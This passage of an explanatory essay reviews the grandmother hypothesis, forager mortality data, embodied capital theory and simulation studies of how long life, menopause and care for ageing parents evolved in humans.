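# The grandmother hypothesis and care for parents who remain useful to their children

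## Why life after menopause and care for parents need explaining

According to the grandmother hypothesis in evolutionary biology, human longevity evolved because older women who could no longer bear children helped their daughters to have more children or their grandchildren to survive. Women lose the ability to bear children at around 50 and commonly live for decades afterwards, a pattern that biologists have otherwise found in the wild only among a few toothed whales. Another unusual human behaviour is filial care, in which adult children use their own time and resources to help their ageing parents, commonly by feeding, housing and nursing them. Far fewer biologists have tried to explain filial care than long life after menopause.

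### How long foragers live

Life after menopause and care for old parents need an evolutionary explanation only if people reached old age before modern medicine, and the best evidence from recent foragers indicates that many did. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan 2007) compiles death records for small societies with little or no access to modern medicine. In its five hunter-gatherer groups (the Hadza of Tanzania, the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela, the !Kung of southern Africa and the Agta of the Philippines), life expectancy at birth ran from 21 to 37 years. But on average 57 percent of children reached 15, 64 percent of those reached 45, and anyone who reached 45 could expect about 20 more years. So a life expectancy of about 30, the figure many people have heard for the distant past, does not imply that hardly anyone lived to see a grandchild.

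These figures are consistent because so many of the deaths came early. The 57 percent of foragers who reached 15 died at about 53 on average, which contributes 0.57 × 53, or roughly 30 years, to life expectancy at birth. The other 43 percent, most of whom died as infants or small children, added very little. Average life expectancy at birth across the five groups is therefore 31, even though people did not tend to die around that age.

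A more useful number for adults is the modal age of death, the age at which the most adults die. Gurven and Kaplan put it at about 72, with a range of 68 to 78 across the groups with good records. The peak is broad, and only about a quarter of adult deaths among the Hadza and the Ache come at or after it. Sweden in the 1750s was similar, with a life expectancy at birth of 34, and people who reached 45 could expect to live another 20 years. Chimpanzees die much younger. Only 3 percent reach 45 in the wild. In captivity, with food and protection, 20 percent do, but they then have only about 7 years left.

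Forager women have their last child well before menopause. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) gives a median age at last birth of about 38. A woman who had her last baby at that age and lived to 45 could expect about 27 years between that birth and her death.

This is less certain for the deep past, because the samples are small (the Hadza figures rest on 125 deaths, the Hiwi figures on 107) and recent foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* argues that the Hiwi, who have high rates of violent death, may resemble Palaeolithic people more closely than better-known groups do. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* also reports a life expectancy at birth of only 27.6 years for women and 21.1 for men. Still, even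 at Hiwi death rates, 29 percent of those born reach 45 and then live about 18 more years, so ancient populations with such rates would have had some old women, though fewer. *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* describes a vigorous debate over whether some earlier human ancestors lived long enough to have a post-reproductive life at all.

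### The force of selection

Long life after the last birth is a puzzle because of a theory of ageing that biologists developed in the 1950s and 1960s. *The Challenges of Evolutionary Biodemography and the Example of Menopause* traces the importance of the subject to Peter Medawar's work in 1952. The central idea is the force of selection, or how strongly natural selection acts on survival at a given age. A mutation that kills its carriers at 20 soon disappears, because most of them die with few children or none. If a mutation instead kills women at 60, they have already had all their children by 40 or so and passed it to about half of them, so it spreads as well as the harmless version of the gene. Over many generations, harmful mutations that act late in life accumulate.

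Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, natural selection, and the evolution of senescence*, added a second argument for the same conclusion. Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects. A gene that adds vigour in youth but causes damage later can spread, because youth contributes more to reproduction. Williams concluded that post-reproductive periods should be "short and infrequent in any wild population".

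The mathematics came from Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*. Hamilton worked out how much a small change in mortality at one age alters the rate at which a population grows. In a population of constant size, the answer for age *a* is proportional to

S(a) = sum of l(x) × m(x) over all ages x later than a

where l(x) is the chance that a newborn girl is still alive at age x, and m(x) is the number of daughters that a woman of that age bears. S(a) is the share of a lifetime's expected reproduction that still lies ahead. It can only stay level or fall as age rises, so a harmful effect always matters at least as much when it comes earlier. After the last birth every m(x) is zero, and so is S(a).

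Davison and Gurven (2022) report in *The importance of elders* that hunter-gatherers have 37 percent of their direct reproduction ahead of them at age 30 and 8 percent at age 40. They call the years after this share reaches zero the "selection shadow". On this theory, as Lee (2014) points out in *Intergenerational Transfers, Social Arrangements, Life Histories, and the Elderly*, death rates should rise sharply once childbearing ends, but they rise steadily instead. In Gurven and Kaplan's data, the yearly risk of death is about 1 percent at age 10 and 2 percent at 40, then doubles before 60 and again by 70.

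Children's long dependence can explain part of the gap. Human children depend on others for food for up to two decades, so a child born when its mother is 38 may need her until her late fifties. Selection on a mother's survival could plausibly continue until then for this reason alone, and Hamilton's formula leaves it out. Women's survival through their sixties, when most of their children are grown, is harder to explain.

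### What a grandchild is worth

Most explanations use inclusive fitness, an idea Hamilton had already published. Hamilton (1964) began with parental care. A gene that makes parents feed their young can spread because each of the young has an even chance of carrying the same gene. Hamilton observed that offspring are not very special in this respect, since a full sibling is just as closely related. Inclusive fitness is therefore an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, counting relatives' offspring in proportion to relatedness, the expected share of genes that two relatives have by common descent. Relatedness is a half between parent and child and a quarter between grandparent and grandchild.

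From this comes Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a costly act of help when

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between the two. Take a woman who could either have one more child or put the same effort into helping her daughter. Here r is a half and c is 1, so b has to be more than 2. Counting genes directly gives the same answer, as Chapman (2025), in *The Evolution of Menopause in Mammals and its Unsolved Mysteries*, does: a child adds 0.5 to a parent's fitness, and a grandchild shares 0.25 of its genes with its grandmother. Two extra grandchildren equal one extra child. They do have to be extra, though. A grandchild who would have lived anyway adds nothing to the case for grandmothers' help.

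### Three questions that people run together

Why fertility ends near 50, why life continues afterwards and why children support their parents are separate questions, and an answer to one may not help with another. How demanding it is to require two extra grandchildren for each child a woman forgoes depends on which question is being asked.

A woman whose fertility ends early gives up children she might have had. Michael Cant, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Exeter, argues in Scientific American's *The Origin of Menopause* that grandmothers do help their descendants, but that in data from hunter-gatherers the benefit is too small to make up for not having children between 40 and 50.

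A woman of 60 can no longer have children, so she gives up no births by helping her grandchildren. If she keeps even a fraction of a grandchild alive, on average, that adds to the evolutionary benefit of her survival. But a body that lasts to 70 needs upkeep from the start, and energy that goes into upkeep at 25 cannot go into a pregnancy at 25. *Caring for parents* (Garay, Számadó and colleagues, 2018) models this trade-off and finds that if grandmothers do nothing for their grandchildren, the best strategy is to put no energy into living past fertility. Their help therefore has to make up for the reproduction lost to upkeep, but that loss may be a good deal smaller than one child.

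Kristen Hawkes, the anthropologist who has done most to develop the grandmother hypothesis, disagrees with Cant on roughly this point. She told Scientific American that women do not stop having children early by the standards of other apes, and that humans are unusual in how slowly the rest of the body ages. If so, Cant's calculations could be correct without undermining Hawkes's explanation of long life. Chapman also finds that comparisons between species support "living longer" more than "stopping early". Hawkes concedes that someone still has to explain why fertility did not extend along with the lifespan. Hagen reports that debate continues over virtually every hypothesis in the field, including the possibility that life after menopause is a by-product with no function.

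### Why care for parents is the harder case

A downward transfer is food, time or knowledge that an older generation gives to a younger one. Egg yolk is an ancient example. An upward transfer goes from adult children to their parents. Among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, the net flow of food is downward. Davison and Gurven calculate that the average age at which people produce food is about a decade higher than the average age at which they eat it, compared with a gap of 2.6 years for chimpanzees. Most adults are net producers, who bring in more food than they eat. Gurven told Fernandez, who was writing for the University of California, that elders become net consumers by about their mid-seventies. Since the modal age at death among foragers is about 72, it must have been fairly unusual for a parent to be purely a burden for many years.

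Hamilton's rule seems at first to rule out the evolution of upward transfers, from children to parents. A 65-year-old mother's relatedness to her child is a half, but she will bear no more offspring, so the benefit of helping her is zero and can't outweigh any loss to the giver. Chu and Lee (2013), in *On the evolution of intergenerational division of labor, menopause and transfers*, describe the same difficulty. They argue that a young adult who feeds her mother reduces her own reproduction and gets no immediate return, so a mutation for doing this "could hardly invade". Yet Arnot and Mace (2021), in *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations*, find that care for elderly parents is a norm across cultures, including among hunter-gatherers, and that some countries require it by law.

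Feeding a mother who is past menopause can increase a daughter's own reproductive success if the mother helps keep the daughter's children alive. The daughter benefits when this help gains her more surviving children than she gives up by sharing her food. If the grandmother helps a sister's children instead, more than two of them must survive as a result for each child the daughter gives up, because a niece or nephew shares a quarter of her genes and her own child shares half.

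Few comparable cases are known in other animals, and Chu and Lee think that sacrifice by young adults for old parents may be unique to humans. *Aid to a Declining Matriarch in the Giant Otter (Pteronura brasiliensis)* (Davenport, 2010) describes the best-documented exception, a family followed for several years in Manu National Park in Peru. In 2007 the breeding female failed to reproduce and seemed to be in physical decline. Over 41 hours of observation she begged from her relatives 43 times and got food 11 times, whereas in the three previous years most food had passed from old to young. This evidence comes from one family in one season. Some whales live long after their last birth, and older whales may guard the young while others hunt, but Chu and Lee know of no evidence that other whales feed the guards. If none do, survival past fertility is not enough to produce care for parents, though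 whales are hard to watch and such feeding would be easy to miss.

These calculations concern evolved function, the benefit that caused selection to favour a behaviour. An individual's motive for the behaviour can be quite different. For example, people usually eat because they are hungry, not because they want to repair tissue. Chu and Lee suggest that daughters feed their mothers and grandmothers mind their grandchildren out of altruism, and that these impulses evolved because together they left more descendants. As a sign that feeling is involved, they mention that people gave up resources to bury their parents thousands of years ago, when life was hard. Burial is decent evidence of attachment, since the dead cannot return the favour, but it is much weaker evidence that the attachment came from selection rather than custom. A motive may also persist after the benefit has gone. Garay and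 colleagues suggest that this applies to care for parents today, when the conditions that once favoured it may no longer hold.

### The two claims

The grandmother hypothesis is that people live long because older women's help increased their daughters' births or their grandchildren's survival. A second claim is that care for parents evolved partly because parents went on giving such help. Either could be true without the other. Long life might have another cause, and old parents might still have been useful enough to be worth feeding. Or grandmothers might have lengthened human life while care for parents grew out of custom or bonds formed in childhood. The only firm link between the claims is the order of events, since children can only support parents who are still alive, and in Chu and Lee's model transfers from younger to older generations can evolve only after menopause has. The second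 claim also interests people thinking about AI, some of whom hope that systems more capable than humans would look after people as grown children look after ageing parents. Evolution gives less support to that hope if such care depended on what the parents could still give.

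## The grandmother hypothesis

Williams and Hamilton, whose work made long life after menopause a puzzle, each suggested an explanation. Williams proposed in 1957 that at some point in human evolution a woman of 45 or 50 began to leave more descendants if she stopped "dividing her declining faculties" between the children she had and new ones. In his account, late births had become more dangerous, and a mother's death did more harm to her surviving children. Hamilton suspected in 1966 that older women had been valuable to their families as mothers or grandmothers. Hawkes, in *The Centrality of Ancestral Grandmothering in Human Evolution*, credits both men and the geneticist Ronald Fisher with elements of the later hypothesis.

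Williams was explaining why fertility stops. In *Grandmothers and the Evolution of Human Longevity*, Hawkes (2003) points out that his proposal assumes ancestors who already aged as slowly as modern people. Hawkes instead starts with an ape that had its last young in its forties and seldom lived much longer, so she has to explain only the extra decades of life. In her proposal, an older woman helps her daughters' children, whereas in Williams's she mainly helps her own.

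### Fieldwork with the Hadza

Hawkes and James O'Connell, another anthropologist at the University of Utah, lived with the Hadza of northern Tanzania in the 1980s. According to the University of Utah's *Grandmas Made Humans Live Longer* (2012), they watched older women spend their days collecting tubers and other foods for their grandchildren. They formally proposed the grandmother hypothesis in 1997 with Nicholas Blurton Jones of the University of California, Los Angeles.

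One Hadza staple is a large root that grows deep, and digging it out takes strength. Hadza children forage energetically, but the youngest are not much good at digging. Women past menopause were especially active diggers. The researchers recorded how women spent their time and compared their foraging with children's nutrition, judged by weight. A child was usually better nourished when its mother foraged more. This link disappeared when the mother had a newborn, because nursing women spend less time foraging. Weaned children's nutrition then depended on how much their grandmother foraged.

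This switch is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because shared genes or a good campsite don't easily explain why the grandmother's work would start to matter just when a new baby arrived. A simple correlation between a grandmother's work and a child's weight couldn't rule out these or other reasons why children in hard-working families might grow well.

Still, in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, Hawkes describes the first set of observations as a small sample. The evolutionary argument also requires more children to survive, not just to weigh more. And the Hadza may not be typical. In *Demography of grandmothering*, Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025) found little grandmothering among Agta foragers in the Philippines, where grandmothers had dependent children of their own until age 52 on average.

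### From tubers to longer lives

Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1998), in *Grandmothering, menopause, and the evolution of human life histories*, combined the Hadza findings with evolutionary ecologist Eric Charnov's general theory of mammalian lives. They start from the age at which female apes and women stop having young. Almost all women in forager societies have their last baby before 45. Records for chimpanzees are thin, but they suggest a similar age. Flo, the matriarch whom Jane Goodall followed at Gombe in Tanzania, last gave birth in her early forties. Captive chimpanzees aged 15 to 25 conceived about five times as often per cycle as those aged 35 to 48. Two captive chimpanzees aged 48 and 50 had the hormone levels of animals approaching menopause. In a well-nourished sample of American women, menopause came at about 51 on average.

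The rest of the body ages more slowly in humans than in chimpanzees. Goodall classed Gombe chimpanzees as old from age 33, and the few that lived that long became frail and emaciated and had trouble climbing. Forager women are still having children at that age, and they usually stay strong well beyond it.

Mammals can evolve fertility that lasts well past 50. Hawkes notes that elephants give birth in their sixties and that whalers have found fin whales pregnant in their eighties. Longer-lived species also tend to start adult life with more eggs. Later fertility may still have been hard for an ape to evolve, but the limits of mammalian eggs alone can't explain the age of menopause in humans. If they could, the similarity between apes and women would reveal little about selection.

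Young apes feed themselves after weaning, largely on soft fruit and leaves. As Africa became drier, forests shrank and plants that could survive a dry season spread. These plants keep their nutrients in hard-shelled seeds, nuts or underground tubers. Adults with enough strength and skill can get at this food, but small children can get almost none of it. A mother could follow the retreating forest, or she could stay and keep feeding her young after weaning, which delayed her next child.

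An older female whose own fertility was ending had no infant to carry or nurse, so she could feed her weaned grandchild. Her daughter could then conceive again sooner, and would have more children without putting the earlier ones at risk.

At first few females would have lived long enough to help their daughters. Those who aged a little more slowly could help for longer and left more grandchildren, some of whom inherited the slower ageing. Hawkes supposes that the australopithecines, the small-brained upright apes from which humans descend, had reached a balance at which putting more into maintaining the body would have reduced births overall. Grandmothers' help changed that balance. A longer-lived female would bear young more slowly on her own, but with her mother's help she could bear them faster than a shorter-lived female without help.

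Slower ageing could have saved many lives. Robert Ricklefs, whose work on birds and mammals Hawkes uses, estimated in 1998 that ageing causes less than 8 percent of adult deaths in species whose adults live just under two years on average, because accidents and predators kill nearly all of them first. He put the share at 69 percent where adults average just over 15 years, roughly the figure for great apes.

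Hawkes argues that fertility did not lengthen along with life because a grandmother with a baby of her own is a poor helper. In a lineage whose females stayed fertile for longer, daughters would get less help, nothing would offset the disadvantages of more durable bodies, and selection would again favor shorter lives. This argument is reasonable, though it is made in words rather than with a mathematical model, and it works only if a woman's help is worth more than the late births she might otherwise have.

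Hagen reports that studies have found that children produce a surprisingly large amount of food themselves. This is compatible with Hawkes's argument, which requires only that small children couldn't get some important foods on their own. But the more food children could gather, the less they needed their grandmothers' help.

### Late maturity and early weaning

In *Human Life Histories*, Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones describe an odd mix of slow and fast features in humans. Children depend on others for a long time, women have their first baby late, and people can live longer than any other land animal. Yet mothers wean early and have babies close together, whereas species that mature late normally breed slowly.

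Charnov's theory explains the slow features. A young animal uses its energy to grow, and at maturity it redirects that energy into offspring. Bigger adults have more energy to redirect, so waiting pays, but an animal that waits too long may die before it breeds. Lower adult death rates therefore favour later maturity. Within a group of related species the two are tied together closely:

α × M ≈ constant

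where α is the age at maturity and M is the yearly death rate of adults. If M falls by half, α should double. Humans mature far later than other primates and live far longer, and the product of the two numbers still falls where it does for the rest. Hawkes concludes that late maturity came with long life and needs no cause of its own.

A similar rule links maturity to births. The product of α and b, the yearly birth rate, is also roughly constant. Helen Alvarez, a co-author of the 1998 paper, compared 16 primate species in 2000 and found that women in their childbearing years have babies faster than their age at maturity predicts. But the human birth rate comes close to the primate rule when it is averaged over all of adult life, including the decades after menopause. On Hawkes's reading, older women's work supports part of younger women's fertility. It also makes early weaning possible,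 because a mother can stop nursing sooner if somebody else helps to feed the child.

The grandmother hypothesis also accounts for the age of puberty and the spacing of babies, which is impressive for an idea about old women. But other causes could produce the same patterns. Under Charnov's theory, anything that made adults die less often should delay maturity, and a father, an aunt or an older child who brought in enough food could also let a mother wean early.

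Fossils give some evidence about the timing. *Homo erectus*, which appeared a little under two million years ago, was larger than the australopithecines and matured later, which by Charnov's rule implies that adults lived longer. It also had smaller teeth and spread from Africa as far as Indonesia. Reliable evidence of big-game hunting and the very large brains of later humans both date from the last half million years or so, and Hawkes argues that they therefore came too late to have started the change. This is a fair objection to an older theory in which hunting fathers made long childhoods possible, but it is much weaker as evidence for grandmothers, because fossils don't show who dug the tubers.

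### A simulation in which grandmothers made no difference

For years the hypothesis was a verbal argument, and no one had shown that grandmothers' help was large enough for longer lives to evolve. Kachel, Premo and Hublin (2011), in *Grandmothering and natural selection*, tested it with a computer simulation. Each simulated person inherited two copies of a gene for longevity, and mutations could lengthen or shorten life. In some runs, grandmothers improved their grandchildren's survival and allowed earlier weaning. The population stayed at about 1,000 and evolved for 10,000 simulated years.

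Kachel and colleagues found that longevity rose by about five years whether or not grandmothers helped. They concluded that the benefits of this help were too small to lengthen life, largely because selection on women near or past the end of childbearing is weak. But grandmothers could shorten the reproductive period when their help led to earlier weaning, although help from anyone else would have had the same effect. This is nearly the reverse of Hawkes's position that grandmothers lengthened life without changing when fertility ended.

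Hawkes, Kim and colleagues (2011) reran the model in *A reappraisal of grandmothering and natural selection*. Their main objection was that longer life had no disadvantage in the model. A mutation for long life raises the chance of surviving the childbearing years, so if it has no disadvantage it will spread with or without grandmothers. Males strengthened the effect because females in the model chose mates at random from adult males of any age, so a male who lived longer had more chances to become a father.

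The runs were also short. At 20 years per generation, 10,000 years is 500 generations. With a mutation rate of 0.05 and a typical mutation of half a year, the new variation that builds up is

0.05 × 0.5² × 500 = 6.25

Hawkes and colleagues take this to mean that longevity could rise by at most about 6.25 years, and that a rise of five years was therefore close to the limit and a sign of strong selection. This inference is rough because 6.25 is a variance, measured in years squared, and does not set a limit on change in years.

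In longer runs, they simulated four versions, with and without grandmothers and with and without fertile old men, 25 times each for about 200,000 years. Little changed in the first 10,000 years of any version. After that, fertile old men greatly increased longevity. When male fertility declined with age as female fertility does, grandmothers clearly sped up the increase. But longevity rose even with neither grandmothers nor fertile old men, because living longer still had no disadvantage in the model. The reruns undo Kachel's negative result but don't give the grandmother hypothesis much positive support, since lives lengthened in all four versions.

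### Simulations in which life lengthened

Kachel and colleagues published a reply, *Grandmothering and natural selection revisited*, and the exchange also prompted a new model. In *Increased longevity evolves from grandmothering*, Kim, Coxworth and Hawkes (2012) gave long life a disadvantage and deliberately kept grandmothers' help weak. A female could help only between the ages of 45 and 75, and could look after only one child at a time. The child had to be at least two, but could be anyone's. Over 24,000 to 60,000 simulated years, the average adult lifespan after maturity rose from 25 years to 49, and the share of females who were of an age to help rose from 1 percent to about 43 percent.

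That is suspiciously fast. In *Grandmothering drives the evolution of longevity in a probabilistic model*, Kim, McQueen and colleagues (2014) rebuilt the simulation so that births, deaths and mutations could happen at random at any moment. The population again held about 1,000 individuals. Each had an expected adult life span, L, the average number of years an adult still had to live. Children inherited an average of their parents' L values, and one in twenty had a mutation that typically changed L by about 5 percent.

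Most other ages depended on L. Young could feed themselves at age L/6, and females matured at age L/2.5 + 2. Weaning was fixed at age two and the end of fertility at 45. A mother could conceive again only once her child fed itself or went to a grandmother. Conception and pregnancy then took a year on average. The table shows the results for an ape-like and a human-like life span.

| | L = 24 years | L = 42 years |
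|---|---|---|
| Young feed themselves at | 4 | 7 |
| First birth at | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Gap between births without help | about 5 years | about 8 years |
| Females too frail to help at | 48 | 75 |

Under these assumptions, longer-lived mothers start having children later, and each child occupies them for longer. Without grandmothers, the population's growth rate fell once L passed 18, and the population died out when L was 29 or more. With grandmothers, it could grow at any L up to 60, because a mother could hand a weaned child to a grandmother and conceive again.

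Kim and colleagues first ran the model 30 times without grandmothers, for a million years each time. Eight populations went extinct, and the others ended with an average L of 22.0. They then ran the model 30 more times with grandmothers, for two million years each time, starting from one of the surviving populations, which had an L of 20.6. In 21 runs L climbed above 38 and settled at about 41. One population was still climbing at the end, and eight stayed below 23. The climb took roughly 250,000 to 300,000 years, five to ten times as long as in the earlier model, and no population settled in between.

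These results differ from Kachel's mainly because Kim's models assume that longer life puts mothers at a disadvantage. This disadvantage keeps lives short until grandmothers take over some of the mothers' work. Without it, lives lengthen whether or not grandmothers help. The length of the runs matters less, though 10,000 years would have been too short to see the change in Kim's models either.

This part of Kim's argument is stronger, because a body that lasts longer almost certainly has some disadvantage. But the size of the disadvantage matters as much as its existence, and nobody has measured it in males. Kim and colleagues assume that longer-lived males compete less well for mates. On the curve they use, an extra year of expected life lowers a male's chance of fathering a child by about 9 percent when L is 20, but by only about 1 percent when L is 41. If the reduction were much larger,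 grandmothers would probably not lengthen life at all. If it were much smaller, selection on males would push L so high that a population without grandmothers would die out, as happened in the eight extinctions.

The model's results depend heavily on the age at which children can feed themselves. When Kim and colleagues lowered that age by 10 percent, ape-like populations settled at an L of 17.7, too short for almost anyone to become a helper, and adding grandmothers for a million years did not lengthen their lives. When they raised it by 10 percent, populations without grandmothers soon died out. They conclude that great apes live at the edge of a narrow range of conditions in which grandmothers can make the difference. The results could equally mean that the model is fragile, and they make Hagen's point about children's own foraging more important than it first appears.

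The simulations can't date the change either. In a related model, Coxworth and colleagues varied only the mutation setting. At 1 percent, 8 of 30 populations reached human-like life spans within two million years. At 4 percent, all 30 did, after an average of about 33,000 years.

Older females in Kim's models give care but receive nothing in return, not even food from their daughters. Even if these models succeeded completely, they would not explain how care for parents evolved.

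### How much of the result belongs to grandmothers

Kim fixed the end of fertility at age 45, and so could not show why it had stayed there. In *Evolution of longevity, age at last birth and sexual conflict with grandmothering*, Chan, Hawkes and Kim (2016) let that age evolve. They used equations instead of simulated individuals, gave the population a more realistic pattern of deaths by age, and had grandmothers help only their own daughters. A living grandmother tripled her daughter's birth rate, which for a human-like life span meant one birth every three years instead of one every nine.

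Average life span rose from 13.9 to 33.0 years over about 30,000 years. (These figures are lower than Kim's because they are close to life expectancy at birth.) The average age at last birth rose only from 45.8 to 48.1. This is the best support so far for Hawkes's claim that grandmothers could lengthen life without lengthening fertility. The result depends on how much grandmothers help. When they multiplied the birth rate by 2.5 instead of 3, the age at last birth rose to 56.

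In this model, changing the strength of grandmothers' help had almost no effect on how long people ended up living, while competition between males had a large effect. Men can father children for longer than women can bear them, so more long-lived men means more competitors for each fertile woman. Grandmothers' help made it possible for the population to evolve beyond an ape-like life span, but the final life span depended mostly on how badly long-lived men did in that competition.

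Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the shapes of the cost curves for both sexes so that a path from ape-like to human-like lives would exist, and that they had no data behind the male curve. Even then, a population could follow that path only if its starting longevity lay between 0.1415 and 0.1548 on their scale from 0 to 1. The model shows that Hawkes's story can be made to work with numbers that resemble real apes and foragers, but it can't show that the story is likely.

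Pang (2020), in *On age-specific selection and extensive lifespan beyond menopause*, criticises writing such costs in by hand and presents a simulation without them. Every individual has separate genes for survival and for reproduction at each age. Mutations are more often harmful than beneficial, so a gene for survival at 60 decays unless survival at 60 is useful. Pang then measured the share of all years lived by adult females that fall after the end of childbearing. This share is about 0.02 for wild chimpanzees, 0.22 for killer whales and between 0.32 and 0.71 for human populations, and Pang used 0.20 as the threshold for a real post-reproductive life.

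When grandmothers cut infant deaths to a tenth, the share was only 0.10, even though this effect is much stronger than the reduction of about half in the Gambian records Pang cites. The share passed 0.20 only when a living mother also benefited her grown children, either by doubling their birth rate (0.23) or by cutting their death rate to a tenth (0.28). This favors Hawkes's argument, in which higher fertility in daughters is central. But when Pang let mothers protect their own infants as well, the shares fell to 0.06 and 0.11. Real mothers do protect their infants, so the successful runs are hard to read as a reconstruction of human history.

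*Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause* describes another set of simulations, which produced menopause and long post-reproductive lives only when individuals could invest in children who had already reproduced. Grandmothering alone was not enough in these simulations either, because cognitive resources were also required. In all these models, help from older females can lengthen life, but usually only when a second condition is met, and researchers assumed the values that most affect the results.

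### Why so few species have grandmothers

If grandmothers' help is so valuable, it is strange that more animals do not live long past their last birth. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering*, compare a female who stops breeding and helps with one who carries on having young. Suppose that conception and pregnancy take p years, that mothers wean at age w, and that young can feed themselves at age i. A female who carries on has one offspring every p + i years. A daughter with a helper can have one every p + w years, because she need only wait until the last one is weaned. An offspring counts for a half and a grand-offspring for a quarter, so helping wins if

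g × ¼ × [1/(p + w) − 1/(p + i)] > ½ × 1/(p + i)

where g is the number of grandchildren she can look after at once, each belonging to a different son or daughter. This simplifies to

g > 2(p + w)/(i − w)

She must also live more than i − w years after her own fertility ends, long enough to see a weaned grandchild through to independence. Field and Bonsall set p to one year and w to two, as Kim did. With these values, their two conditions are as follows.

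| Young feed themselves at | Grandchildren she must look after at once | Years she must live after fertility ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 6 | more than 1 |
| 4 | more than 3 | more than 2 |
| 5 | more than 2 | more than 3 |
| 8 | more than 1 | more than 6 |

Field and Bonsall argue that grandmothering should be rare because it works only when young become independent within a middle range of ages. If they become independent earlier, a grandmother has to look after an unrealistic number of them. If they do so later, she needs to help only one or two but has to live longer.

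The number of grandchildren looks like the harder condition for most animals to meet. In species whose young feed themselves as soon as they are weaned, i − w is zero and no number of grandchildren is enough. This is true of most mammals, including, on Hawkes's account, the other great apes. Humans easily meet the condition of living longer, since foragers who reached 45 could expect about 20 more years. It would have been a serious obstacle only at the beginning, when few females outlived their fertility.

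The comparison also favours continued breeding in one respect, because it assumes that an old female is as likely as her daughter to have a successful birth, with no extra danger to mother or baby. If late births often fail, helping more easily outperforms breeding. The calculation concerns whether females with longer fertility could replace grandmothers who had already evolved. Field and Bonsall say explicitly that it does not explain how grandmothering began.

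Its main attraction is that biologists could measure every quantity in it in the wild. Pilot whales and killer whales live long after their last birth, and Field and Bonsall suggest checking whether these species meet the two conditions. If a species had helpful grandmothers but did not meet the conditions, some other benefit would have to explain why they help, and the link between that help and long life would be in doubt.

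## Skill and food sharing as the cause of long life

Hawkes explains long human lives by what older women did for small children. Hillard Kaplan of the University of New Mexico, Gurven and several other anthropologists think that older men mattered too, and that natural selection favored long life because both sexes became so good at getting food. In their embodied capital theory, embodied capital is the strength, skill and knowledge that people build up over years and that let them produce more. While a child is still growing and learning, someone else must provide food. This is worthwhile only if the child survives and then works for a long time, so a long life is more useful when skills take longer to learn.

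### Producing and eating at each age

Kaplan, Gurven and colleagues (2010), in *Learning, menopause, and the human adaptive complex*, start from the diet of foragers, who live in almost every habitat on land and in each one seek the most nutritious plants and animals, which are also the hardest to get. Children in these societies eat more than they produce until they are 18 to 20. People are strongest in their early to mid-twenties, but they keep learning, and their production peaks after 40. Between 40 and 50 it can be more than four times what it was at 20. After 50 they lose strength faster than they gain skill, and at about 70 they stop producing more than they eat.

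Consumption changes much less than production, since an adult's energy needs stay roughly level from 20 to 60. The production and consumption curves therefore cross at about 20 and again at about 70, and the surplus between those ages feeds the young. Chimpanzees can feed themselves by age five, but they produce little surplus as adults.

Later research has weakened the claim that production peaks so late. Hagen cites an analysis by Koster and colleagues of about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places, in which skill peaked in the early thirties and then stayed fairly flat. Schniter and colleagues found that the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, had acquired most skills by 20, though ratings of their proficiency in producing food rose into their forties. The theory can still hold if skill peaks early and stays flat, because a hunter who is as good at 50 as at 32 still has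 plenty of food to give away. But hunters who finish training by 32 make up for the time they spent on it sooner, so training is a weaker reason for living to 70.

The theory also has to explain why a skilled woman of 45 doesn't use her surplus food to raise more children of her own, perhaps with a daughter's help. The daughter is as closely related to a full sibling as to her own child, so on relatedness alone she would lose nothing by putting off motherhood to help her mother. Young helpers are common in other animals. Kaplan and colleagues answer that childbearing is harder on a woman of 45 than on her daughter of 20. Pregnancy weakens immune defences that are already declining, nursing takes a larger share of her reserves, and her eggs have deteriorated. If her health suffers, her family also loses a food producer near her peak. The family therefore does better when the older woman produces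 food and her daughter has the babies.

Lee and Chu (2023), in *Theoretical perspectives on reproductive aging*, show that the decline of fertility with age needs explaining. In their mathematical model, the best strategy is to have more young later in life, provided that births do not become more demanding, foraging does not get worse and transfers to relatives do not grow. An old animal gains less by using energy to survive, so it has more left for births. Fertility can fall with age when an older female gives heavily to several children or grandchildren, especially if late births are demanding.

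### Men's hunting, learning and menopause

Kaplan and colleagues disagree with Hawkes most sharply about men. They argue that men supply most of the energy for reproduction in most hunter-gatherer groups, since women can't easily hunt while carrying and nursing babies. They also argue that most men stop having children when their wives do. A woman of 20 has reason to prefer a man of 25 to a man of 50 who already has dependants and fewer working years left, so the older man does better to stay married and feed the children and grandchildren he has. Hagen reports that Tsimane grandfathers give their grandchildren more calories than grandmothers do.

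In Hawkes's view, older women prefer to feed their daughters and grandchildren, while men prefer to feed fertile women in competition with other men for mates. In a comparison of ten hunter-gatherer populations, women produced between 0.4 and 1.6 times an adult's daily energy needs and men between 1 and 2.4 times. Men therefore have food to give away, but these totals don't show who eats it. The Tsimane evidence on grandfathers is more direct, but the Tsimane grow crops, and a man can probably keep a harvest for his own family more easily than meat from a large animal.

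Kaplan and colleagues also treat menopause as something that evolved in humans, whereas Hawkes thinks women's fertility ends at about the age it always did. Kaplan's group cites work by Emery Thompson and colleagues, who found that female chimpanzees in good condition showed no significant decline in fertility with age. Tsimane women stop giving birth by their late forties or early fifties, however well nourished they are. Among those aged 35 to 54, the heaviest third were almost twice as likely as the lightest third to give birth in a given year, but fertility fell at a similar rate in both groups. So the decline in fertility with age depends less on general health in women than in chimpanzees. It is harder to tell whether menopause moved to an earlier age, because so few wild chimpanzees live past 45.

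The two theories also explain long childhoods differently. Hawkes argues that small children can't dig up tubers because they are too weak, and that late maturity follows from long life. Kaplan argues that children are dependent largely because they have so much to learn, and that the value of learning made long life worthwhile.

### Selection when relatives share food

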